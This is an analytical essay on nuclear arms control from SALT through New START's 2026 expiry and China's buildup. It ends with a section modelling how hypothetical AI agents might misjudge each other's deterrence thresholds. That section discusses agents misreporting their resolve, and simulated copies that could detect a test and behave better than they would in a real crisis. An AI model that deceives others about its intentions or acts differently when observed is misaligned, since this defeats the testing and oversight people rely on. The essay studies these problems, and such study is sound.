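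Green thinks governments compete in whatever way suits their political systems and economies. The United States was good at technology but found it hard to raise more resources for defence, which would explain why it used SALT to limit the number of weapons while improving its own. Schlesinger told the British defence minister that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made arms agreements harder to verify. His remark is hard to reconcile with a belief that both sides were safe and only needed to stop competing.

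In *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) praised Green's book, but two of them disputed important parts of it. Charles Glaser, one of the scholars whose theory Green attacks, thought the nuclear balance was less delicate than Green claims. He also thought Green underestimates the influence of military interests on arms control policy and does not fully explain why civilian leaders supported counterforce so consistently.

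Fiona Cunningham argued that most of the supposed benefits of winning the arms race require an enemy to behave differently in a crisis because the other side has a better arsenal. But Green does not challenge the claim that such advantages do not affect the outcome of crises once both sides can destroy each other. If that claim is true, it is unclear what the winner gains, except perhaps that its rival has less money.

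Green replied that Glaser was asking him for stronger evidence than supporters of the military-interest explanation had ever produced. In thousands of declassified documents from three administrations, Green had found repeated signs that civilian leaders made the decisions, and relatively little sign that the armed services had blocked arms control or pushed counterforce through. These findings are a good reply to the charge that generals controlled policy, but they don't show that the civilians were working from accurate estimates.

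The Soviet evidence supports Green's view of a fragile balance more for the Soviet side than for the American. In 1979 Moscow could count on only about 300 of its 1,400 ICBMs surviving an American first strike, and several Soviet institutes feared that what remained of the command system could launch only a small fraction of those. The American ability to retaliate was much more secure, because of the submarines and because Soviet warheads were less accurate than Washington believed. An American government with the correct figures would have had reason to think it could gain an advantage, but much less reason to fear for its own deterrent. A decision to build more weapons could therefore be a mistake even if it was a rational response to the official estimates.

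## 1991–2026: The dispute over numbers after the Cold War

In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which cut their long-range arsenals rather than only limiting them, as SALT had. Its preamble referred to strengthening "strategic stability", and many scholars have concluded that the two governments had come closer to agreeing on what their forces were for. The historian James Cameron disagrees, arguing in *Negotiating Primacy* that each side brought its own idea of stability to the talks and that Washington's prevailed in the treaty.

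### What START settled

In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the traditional idea that arms control should leave both sides with forces that could survive a first strike, and should limit the weapons and defences that might make such a strike tempting. By 1985 Soviet negotiators were arguing for something close to this. They wanted to restrict American missile defences and long-range cruise missiles, and to keep their own mobile ICBMs. American negotiators said the danger came from heavy Soviet missiles in silos, which were threatening and easy to attack. They described American submarines and bombers as stabilising because they could survive, and said little about how accurate their weapons were becoming.

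Cameron compares the opening positions of 1985 with the final treaty on five issues. Washington won on three. The treaty put no new limits on missile defence, cut heavy Soviet ICBMs from 308 to 154, and set generous rules for cruise missiles on bombers. On cruise missiles at sea, the two sides settled for a high ceiling that neither could verify. Moscow won only on mobile ICBMs, and even there it had to accept restrictions that made them easier to find.

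The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules left out many of the weapons that bombers could carry. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried, and an American B-52 that could carry 20 cruise missiles usually counted as ten. An internal Soviet analysis concluded that the United States would be able to deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

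Cameron's comparison may exaggerate the Soviet defeat, because Moscow could have opened with demands it expected to drop. Some Soviet officials also wanted many of the changes the treaty made. Experts in the Foreign Ministry thought large missiles in silos were too vulnerable, and hoped to shift the force towards mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. But American records support Cameron's account of Washington's aims. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

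Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew how much he was conceding. He told the Politburo in 1987 that an enemy would not attack a country able to inflict unacceptable damage in return, and that if the Soviets tried to match their rivals rifle for rifle, they could forget about building socialism. He called this parity, but he was sizing the Soviet force by the damage it could inflict rather than by the size of the American force, so he could give up weapons that he thought made no difference. He also expected public opinion and economic strain to push American leaders into similar concessions. Cameron calls this mirror-imaging, because the pressure on them was never as strong as the pressure on Gorbachev. By 1991 Gorbachev also needed Western money.

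Equal cuts can leave two sides with very unequal second-strike forces. In the two-sided model, suppose A and B each cut their forces from 200 weapons to 150. A improves its accuracy until each of its weapons can destroy an average of 0.8 B weapons, while B gives up its best silo-killing missiles, so that each of its remaining weapons can destroy an average of only 0.3 A weapons. A would then keep 105 weapons after a first strike by B, while B would keep only 30 after a first strike by A.

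### New START and its expiry

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Like START, it did not limit missile defence and counted bomber weapons leniently. Russia has since asked for talks that also cover missile defence, accurate conventional weapons and weapons in space. Cameron sees this as an attempt to recover some of what Gorbachev gave up.

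New START had been weakening for years before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023, and Russia stopped exchanging data, although both governments said they were still observing the treaty's limits. Putin later offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

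Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, defended the decision at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also include Britain and France.

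Each government was now using Moscow's "equal security" argument from the 1970s, which Washington had rejected at the time.

American and Russian negotiators agreed in February that they should start new talks soon, but their governments spent the following months blaming each other for the lack of an agreement. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva told Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026) that Washington had let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably its ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the envoy had an obvious interest in this explanation. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to negotiate under current conditions. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should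 already have begun, since they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. In their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated the formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They set no limits or timetable.

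Trump's remarks show how easily a leader can move between an absolute standard and a relative one. On the morning of the summit he told Fox News, "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth," according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That is an absolute standard, at the bottom of the range that Payne quoted from believers in small arsenals. Within days, Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026) reported his warning that China could catch up with the United States within a decade. In that warning he judged the U.S. arsenal against China's, a comparison that would matter little if the United States needed only ten weapons.

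As of December 2026, no treaty limits any of the three arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces, estimates that Russia and the United States each deploy about 1,800 warheads, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). The estimate includes all the weapons at bomber bases, so it does not show that either country has exceeded the old limit of 1,550.

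### How many warheads China has

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and for decades kept a force that was small by American or Soviet standards. It has always said it would never use nuclear weapons first. Its stated policy is to keep its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", to deter others from using or threatening nuclear weapons against it. This is an absolute rule, but as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Beijing has never said how large the minimum is. It has never published the size of its arsenal either.

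In July 2026, Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimated China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gave the same figure in June. The Pentagon said in its latest report, published in December 2025, that the stockpile had remained in the "low 600s" through 2024.

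These three figures are not fully independent. Hans Kristensen works for both the Federation and SIPRI, as Breaking Defense (2025) notes. He and his colleagues can also match the Pentagon's total from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos, but Kristensen's team has found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, acknowledges that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

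Kristensen and colleagues also review earlier American estimates.

| Date | Agency | Estimate of the stockpile then | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Defense Intelligence Agency | 150–360 | More than 800 by 1994 |
| 1999 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Not given | More than 460 by 2020 |
| 2020 | Pentagon | Low 200s | Not given |
| 2021 | Pentagon | Not given | 700 by 2027, up to 1,000 by 2030 |
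| 2022 | Pentagon | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2024 | Pentagon | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| December 2025 | Pentagon | Low 600s through 2024 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The Pentagon has not repeated its projection for 2035 since 2022. It seems to have calculated both that figure and the one for 2030 by assuming that China would keep adding warheads at its recent rate. China added about 100 a year from 2020 to 2024, but SIPRI estimates that it added only about 20 in 2025. China could still reach 1,000 by 2030, but it would have to add 75 to 95 a year, which is nearly its earlier pace.

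China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads, but a much larger force would require new production. China is building two reactors that could supply the plutonium, although it says they are for civilian use. As with the Soviet missile factories of the 1950s, the capacity to produce more weapons is weak evidence that a country plans to do so.

Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon has a record of underestimating China's nuclear forces. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". That cannot be literally true, because the projections of 1984 and 1999 were both far too high. Even the 2021 projection of 700 warheads by 2027 will prove too high if China keeps adding warheads at its 2025 pace.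 In the terms used here, Schneider alleges an error in estimating the rival's force. The evidence suggests that American agencies have both overestimated and underestimated China's.

### What the new weapons are for

Since 2020 China has been building about 350 missile silos, most of them in three fields in its northern deserts. Senior American officers have said that China has given up its old standard of a minimum force and seeks to match or surpass the United States. If they are right, anyone who still expects China to stop at a minimum has misjudged how it decides how much is enough.

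Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China's expansion will bring parity. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the current American stockpile of about 3,700. One American general replied that readiness and posture matter as well as numbers. But China remains well behind on those measures too, since SIPRI estimates that it has deployed only about 34 warheads and keeps the rest in storage.

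The size of China's force today does not show what China will want in twenty years. Americans learned from the Soviet build-up after the mid-1960s that a rival's current force is a poor guide to its later aims. Still, a government trying to catch up quickly would be unlikely to slow down with about a sixth of its rival's warheads unless something such as corruption or a shortage of material forced it to.

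*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) draws on Chinese sources to argue that China is following the same nuclear strategy against a different adversary. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders have always sized the force to deal with the country they saw as their main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and they came to judge the force sufficient. Their main enemy is now the United States, which has better means of finding and destroying Chinese missiles.

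Suppose, in the one-sided calculation, that China wants 50 warheads to reach American targets and that four-fifths of its missiles work. If half the force survives a first strike and nine in ten of the remaining warheads get past missile defences, China needs about 140 warheads. If only a fifth survives and seven in ten get through, it needs about 450. If only a tenth survives and seven in ten still get through, it needs almost 900. China could therefore make its arsenal several times larger without changing how much retaliation it thought necessary.

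Chinese military writing gives some support to this explanation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Some of the researchers doubt that China's arsenal would survive an AI-guided American strike. Other studies examine how AI might help Chinese missiles get past defences. The investigation does not show that AI can already find mobile or hidden missiles, and it includes no official statement from Beijing. If these researchers are wrong and their government believes them, China is overestimating the share of its force that the United States could destroy, and will build too large a force.

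The silos fit Zhang's explanation even though they cannot move to evade better surveillance. An attacker who wanted to aim two warheads at each of 350 silos would need 700, nearly half the number New START allowed, and would have to target the empty silos too unless it knew which they were. Silos also suit a force that plans to launch before incoming warheads land. According to Korda, the Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert commanders within three or four minutes.

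American officials treat this as a change in China's posture. Kristensen and colleagues think it may only protect the force against a surprise attack, and cite a 2023 article by Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Langset Trøan in support. They note that the United States and Russia maintain the same ability to launch quickly and call it stabilising. On their reading, Americans have mistaken a worried government for an ambitious one, and so misjudged the sizing rule. Americans misread Soviet preparations for quick launches in much the same way.

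But a wish to retaliate does not explain everything China seems to be building. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons for accurate missiles with regional range. These weapons add little to the threat against American cities and would be more useful for responding to a limited nuclear attack, or for threatening one in a war over Taiwan. The evidence for these warheads is uncertain, though, and there may be few of them.

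Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports a different explanation from Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy. He thinks Chinese leaders came to believe that their apparent weakness was inviting American pressure, and that they want to undermine America's confidence in its overall dominance. If so, Beijing would want more than missiles that can survive an attack. It would also be trying to deter acts well short of nuclear attack, and would think this takes a larger force. Zhao's reading implies that outsiders have misjudged what Beijing believes about the American threshold. Because dominance is relative, his reading may also imply that China sizes its force against America's, though China could meet its goal without reaching parity.

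Zhao adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. This weakens every interpretation of that strategy based on Chinese writings, including Zhao's own. Some Chinese authors may know as little about official thinking as the Soviet officers who wrote about nuclear victory.

Beijing's statements about arms control fit more than one of these readings. China has long refused to negotiate limits until the two larger arsenals shrink. Before the summit, Trump described the Chinese position as an offer to stop if he cut 2,000 weapons. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China, so if his account is accurate, Beijing was not asking for equality. But Trump was paraphrasing, and there is no sign of a formal offer.

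Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first in his published statement for the summit. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, but a single omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still insists on the condition.

### Whether two rivals require more American warheads

By mid-2025 the Pentagon was exploring options for a nuclear build-up, according to Breaking Defense. The argument for one begins with the possibility that Russia and China might attack together, or that one might attack while the other waited. We can extend the two-sided model by adding a third side, C:

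xA = T + k·(xB + xC)

B and C each build T + k·xA weapons, since they fear A but not each other. With the usual values (T = 100, k = 0.5), A needs 400 weapons and B and C build 300 each. If B had been A's only rival, A and B would each have stopped at 200.

Even this may not be enough for A. If B and C attack together, only 100 of A's weapons survive, and if A fires them all at B, it has none left to threaten C. To have another 100 for C, A needs 600, and B and C then build 400 each. The need to keep weapons for C is the strongest reason to think that deterring two rivals requires a larger force than deterring one. It applies even if A does not try to match their combined total and Beijing wants only a secure deterrent.

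An American planner who wants to destroy enemy missiles before launch has a further reason to want more warheads, because China's new silos would add hundreds of targets to the Russian ones. Under New START's limits, warheads for those silos would have to come from other missions. On this view, existing American plans are based on too low an estimate of the force the United States will face.

Opponents of a build-up can use the same model. Its results are so large because each weapon in it can destroy half a weapon on the other side. If each can destroy only a fifth of a weapon, as might be true against a force kept largely on submarines, A needs about 150 weapons against a joint attack, compared with 125 against a single rival. Keeping a reserve for the second rival would raise the requirement to about 260. That is still a large increase, but the United States starts with many more weapons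 than A does.

If the United States reserved McNamara's 400 delivered weapons for each of two rivals, it would need 800, about half the 1,550 warheads New START allowed. The comparison is rough because his weapons averaged more than a megaton, some of today's would be lost in an attack, and he was measuring damage rather than deterrence. But anyone who says that 1,550 warheads are too few to deter two rivals needs to explain why deterrence should require so much more damage than McNamara thought sufficient.

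The United States also has about 1,900 undeployed warheads in its stockpile. It could load some of these onto existing missiles if China expanded faster than expected, so the case for preparing to deploy more is stronger than the case for making more. A larger American force would probably also lead rivals to change theirs. If Zhang is right, China is building because it fears an American first strike, and additional accurate American warheads would increase that fear. Opponents of a larger force can therefore accuse its supporters of setting the rival's threshold too high and of treating an absolute sizing rule as a relative one. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) says that no nuclear state other than the United States and Russia currently sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons.

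The two camps mostly disagree about what American nuclear weapons should be able to do, and even an accurate count of Chinese warheads cannot settle that. If American forces only have to retaliate against Russian and Chinese society, the present number is probably enough for both. If they also have to destroy both countries' missiles, the requirement rises with every silo China digs, even if the silo is empty.

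A limit on launchers might be easier to agree on than a limit on warheads. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that all three countries could voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, who thinks China would probably remain below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could accept such a limit without giving anything up, and would gain formal equality with the other two. But many of its new missiles can carry several warheads, so the limit, like the freeze of 1972, would still allow the number of warheads to grow.

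## How AI agents could misjudge what deters each other

American, Russian and Chinese planners still have to guess at each other's thresholds, because none of them can see inside a rival government. Suppose AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, made some of these guesses instead. Consider two such agents, each acting for a state, for a firm or for itself, and each able to harm the other in retaliation for an attack. The argument does not depend on what form this capacity takes, so we can measure it in units of force, some of which an attack would destroy. Saying that an agent "believes" something means only that it plans as if the thing were true.

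AI agents that control retaliatory forces are hypothetical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, but these roles fall far short of controlling a retaliatory force. Agents that did control one would have to estimate the same quantities as the superpowers did, and differences in their world models, valuations or training could make their estimates wrong.

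### Three sources of error

An agent's world model, its picture of how things work, includes a forecast of what an attack would destroy. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to duplicate, so an agent might keep copies of itself at several sites and resume work after losing one. Two agents could disagree about whether an attacker would reach the other copies too.

Suppose each unit of B's force would permanently destroy only 0.2 units of A's, because A could restore its other losses from copies. Suppose also that A's attacks would do the same to B, and that each wants 100 units to survive an attack. If both estimate these losses correctly, each stops at 125 units. If A instead expects its copies to fail and estimates its loss at 0.8 units, A builds 214 units and B builds 143. B's estimate is still correct, but B has to build more because A's force is larger.

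A's operators could reduce this kind of error by shutting down one site and seeing how long A takes to recover, which is much easier than rehearsing an attack on a field of missile silos. However, the test would cover only the methods of attack they had thought of.

Two agents with the same world model can still differ over which losses matter. Agent A might threaten to shut down agent B's running copies when B doesn't care about them as long as somebody completes its task. If B acts for a firm, it might count only the firm's financial losses. American officials faced a similar problem when they wrote PD-59 and tried to threaten whatever Soviet leaders valued most. They could at least assume that Soviet leaders did not want to die, but A would need evidence that B wants to avoid being shut down.

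The agents may also differ over how much future losses matter. Suppose an attack would gain B 50 at once, and A's retaliation would make B lose 10 a year for ten years, starting a year later. If B counts every year equally, it expects to lose 100 and has no reason to attack. But B might count a loss one year away at 80 per cent of its size, a loss two years away at 64 per cent, and so on. The ten years of losses then count for only about 36, which is less than the 50 B would gain, so B has a reason to attack.

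A would have to threaten just over 14 a year to deter the impatient B, but just over 5 a year to deter the patient one. If A assumes that B's time horizon matches its own, it could overestimate or underestimate the threat it needs by a factor of nearly three.

Training affects what an agent expects others to do. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, one on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. Drivers must pull over for an emergency vehicle to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian rules. Another model described traffic scenes to both copies, and each chose what to do. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without the special training and in 31 with it.

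The experiment shows that two agents can each follow their training correctly and still fail together. The experimenters built the conflict into the training, so the result does not show how often such conflicts would arise on their own. The two models also had the same goal, and a single message between them could have prevented most of the failures.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites an earlier case in which the agents' interests differed. An agent that learned to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than a model that learned to imitate people.

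An agent that has practised against only one type of partner may expect every partner to be of that type. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could make a negotiating agent catastrophically overconfident. In the two-sided model, suppose that all A's training partners followed a relative sizing rule and built 50% more units than A. A therefore builds 400 units, expecting B to build 600. But B wants only 100 of its own units to survive, so it stops at 300.

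A needed only 200 units, but it built more, which pushed B from 200 to 300 and makes B look more ambitious than it is. A could correct this mistake by counting B's units. If it found 300 instead of 600 and cut its own force to match, B could cut too, and both would eventually return to 200.

Mirror-imaging may sometimes be accurate between AI agents. If B is an exact copy of A with the same instructions, A can learn a lot about B's threshold by examining its own. Some decision theorists even argue that an agent should cooperate with an opponent that is similar enough to it, because the opponent will probably make the same choice.

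The case is harder when B started from the same model as A but a different owner trained it further. A then has some reason to expect B to resemble it, but may not know how B differs. The two driving models shared an origin in this way.

### The model with a wrong threshold

As in McNamara's case, if A plans for 200 surviving units when 100 would deter B, A settles at 333 and B at 267. Total forces rise from 400 to 600, or by twice the size of A's error. In general,

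growth in total forces = error in T ÷ (1 − k)

where T is the surviving force that A thinks it needs and k is the number of units that each attacking unit can destroy. With k at 0.5, the total grows by twice the error. At 0.2 it grows by only 1.25 times the error, and at 0.9 by ten times. Agents whose forces are hard to destroy can therefore afford to judge each other badly.

Now suppose A believes that 50 surviving units would deter B. A settles at 133 units and B at 167. If B attacks with its whole force, it destroys 83 of A's units and leaves 50, half the number needed to deter B. B may not want to attack, but A is now unknowingly relying on B's restraint.

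The total falls by 100, again twice the error. Overestimating the threshold wastes A's resources, but underestimating it puts A at risk of attack.

How much A should overbuild depends on what it could lose. Suppose A thinks deterring B is equally likely to require 50, 100 or 200 surviving units. If A plans for 200 instead of 100, it needs another 133 units once B has responded, but it removes a one-in-three chance that B is undeterred. If an undeterred B would attack one time in ten, the extra units have a one-in-thirty chance of preventing an attack. They are worth buying if A would lose more in an attack than the price of 4,000 units.

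The risk of retaliation can easily deter a state that could lose its cities, but a trading agent that could lose a week's profits might reasonably accept that risk.

Experience would not correct the overbuilding. If B never attacks, A cannot tell whether it needed 200 surviving units, whether 50 would have been enough, or whether B never wanted to attack. After an attack, an agent that learns from results could conclude that it had built too little, but it could not learn from peace that it had built too much.

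Overbuilding creates a separate danger while the rival is still catching up. When A first decides that it needs 200 surviving units, it expands from 200 units to 300. A could now destroy 150 of B's 200 units, leaving B with 50 when it wants 100 to survive. B therefore has good reason to wonder whether A is preparing to attack.

### Why asking does not settle it

A could ask B how much damage would deter it, but B gains by naming a low figure. If A believes that 50 surviving units are enough, B can stop at 167 units instead of 200. If B's true threshold is 100, B also gains because 50 surviving units would not deter it. An agent whose threshold really is 50 would also say 50, to save the same 33 units, so A can't tell from the answer whether B's threshold is 50 or 100.

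Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. Cheap talk works well between agents with the same goal because none of them gains by lying, so one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. It fails here because an agent that is hard to deter wants its rival to think it is easier to deter.

This puts an honest agent at a disadvantage. Hammond and colleagues compare such problems to the sale of a used car. The owner of a good car wants to show the buyer its condition, but the buyer cannot take the owner's word for it. Similarly, an agent that would be deterred by 50 surviving units cannot prove it, so the two agents may end up with 400 units between them when 300 would have been enough.

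In a dispute, an agent may instead be tempted to seem willing to bear heavy losses, so that nobody tries to coerce it. If it exaggerates its toughness during a crisis and its mildness during arms talks, its rival has little reason to believe either claim.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used a similar problem to explain why rational states fight at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins, and both know that A has a 60% chance of winning. A can expect 45 from fighting (60 − 15), and B can expect 25 (40 − 15). Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than fighting.

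But suppose A has private reasons to believe its chance of winning is 80 per cent, while B has private reasons to believe its own is 60 per cent. A will not accept less than 65 and B will not accept less than 45, so their minimum demands add up to more than the total available. They could try to compare their reasons, but each has an incentive to overstate its strength and its resolve. Resolve, or willingness to bear losses, is closely related to the deterrence threshold.

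In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power. A side that does not know how much its rival would concede may do best to demand a lot and accept some risk of war. Hammond and colleagues argue that such failures among AI agents come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so making the agents more capable may not prevent them.

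### Why agents can disagree after sharing all their evidence

Even honest agents may fail to agree. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents with a common prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. A common prior means that they started from the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received since. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end.

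For example, suppose that A and B each put the chance that a certain attack would reach A's copies at 50 per cent. Each then privately runs an equally reliable test. A gets a result that is four times as likely if the attack would reach the copies as if it would not, so A raises its estimate to 80 per cent. B gets an equally strong result in the other direction, so B lowers its estimate to 20 per cent.

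When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel out, and both agents return to 50 per cent without exchanging any data. More complicated cases may take several rounds of announcements, but the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that the rounds lead to agreement under fairly general conditions.

The argument fails without a common prior. If A starts at 90 per cent and B at 10 per cent, and they share the results of both tests, the results still cancel out and leave A at 90 and B at 10. Another test result that favours failure by four to one moves A to 97 per cent and B only to 31, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

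Enough evidence would make their estimates converge. Four such results in a row would raise B's estimate from 10 to 97 per cent. But while A can test its backups as often as it likes, it may see how B acts in a real crisis only once or twice.

An AI agent's starting probabilities come largely from its training. Two agents that disagree because their training data differed might resolve the disagreement by exchanging the data and treating it as evidence, if both would have learned the same things from it. But agents with different designs may learn different things from the same data, and rival developers have commercial or military reasons to keep their data secret.

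Aumann's theorem also applies only to beliefs. A and B could agree exactly about what an attack would destroy, and B could still mind the loss less than A would.

### Inspecting and simulating a rival

Cold War planners could not experiment on the leaders they were trying to deter. The General Staff exercise that made Brezhnev turn pale in 1972 came closest, but his own officers ran it. If B is a program, A could in principle run a copy of B through simulated crises, varying the threatened retaliation until it found the level at which the copy stopped attacking. If the copy behaved consistently, A could halve the remaining range with each run and locate a threshold between 0 and 400 units to within one unit in nine runs.

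Hammond and colleagues note that, in theory, agents able to simulate each other this way can provably reduce the losses that mistrust causes. When they wrote, researchers had not yet studied the idea with real-world strategic agents.

However, the copy might detect the simulation and behave better than B would in a real crisis. DiGiovanni and Clifton faced this problem in their own design, in which programs simulate each other repeatedly. They hide from each program how far down the chain of simulations it is. Otherwise, a program could cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real game. A would need to make its simulated crises just as hard to distinguish from real ones.

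Agents could also read each other's code and make commitments that depend on it. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Tennenholtz's solution, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because any change makes the other player's program defect.

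This solution is fragile, because a program that behaved the same way but had one extra space in its code would count as different. A later version by Caspar Oesterheld cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The small probability keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. Two agents might use similar programs to limit their forces, each stopping at 200 units if the other's code would do the same.

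Inspection is harder when the agent is a neural network. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, and nobody could expect to find the agent's threshold written out among them. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together. A must also be sure that the code or weights B shows it are the ones B is running.

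### Disclosure, and what else it reveals

If B could prove its threshold, staying silent would reveal information. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 50, 100, 150 or 200 surviving units, and A plans for the average, 125, when B says nothing. B would prove a threshold of 50 or 100, because A would then build less. If B stayed silent, A would therefore infer that the threshold is 150 or 200 and plan for 175. That would give B a reason to prove a threshold of 150 too, so silence would reveal a threshold of 200. Economists call this process unravelling.

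Unravelling can stop when the proof would also reveal other information. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory. The first does not know whether the second's army is weak or strong. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and the first could attack it by surprise but would have to guess where it is. Suppose the first country would gain 10 from a correct guess and lose 12 from a wrong one. With even odds it would lose 1 on average, so it does not attack.

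Inspectors who came to measure the second country's army would also discover the country's weak point. The second country may therefore refuse to let them in, even if its army is strong and they would confirm it. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little territory, and the second country fights if its army is strong.

In the two-sided model, disclosure can leave the disclosing agent worse off. When A overestimates B's threshold, A has 333 units and B has 267. If B then lets A inspect its code, A learns that 100 surviving units are enough to deter B. But A also learns where B keeps its force, so each of A's units can now destroy 0.8 of B's instead of 0.5. A settles at 250 units and B at 300. Together they own 50 fewer units, but B is worse off because it needs 33 more than before.

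DiGiovanni and Clifton propose solving this by making disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to. In their example, the second country would reveal its strength and its weak point only to a rival whose program had already committed to a peaceful division of the territory. Agents that follow the scheme share information with each other, but they punish any agent that deviates and withhold information from it. They prove that such agents can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others punished it. This includes outcomes that no agent could improve on without making another worse off.

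Their practical version uses programs that cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, as Oesterheld's does, so a cheat can occasionally exploit them. The authors calculate a limit on how much it could gain:

greatest gain from cheating = highest possible payoff × (1 ÷ (1 − ε)² − 1)

where ε is the probability of unconditional cooperation. If the highest payoff is 100 and ε is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain about 2 on average.

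An agent that shows its code to a rival may also reveal private information without learning any of the rival's. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that both agents put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could examine each other completely but report only what the agents' commitments allowed, and the box would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out more.

Rivals would struggle to build a box that both trusted. The researchers who proposed the scheme say that no existing AI system or human institution has the transparency and the power to commit that it requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible ways of making commitments.

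Their proof also assumes a common prior. The scheme can give A reliable information about B, but it does not cover agents that would draw different conclusions from the same information.

Shared training might help with that. Agents built from the same base model may find it easier to reason about each other, and would probably start from similar probabilities. But similar agents can also share a mistake. If both overestimate the threshold and want 200 units to survive, each builds 400, and they have no disagreement that might alert them to the error. Shared training also requires developers to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues think requiring every agent to use the same learning method would be unlikely to help when self-interested developers build their agents independently.

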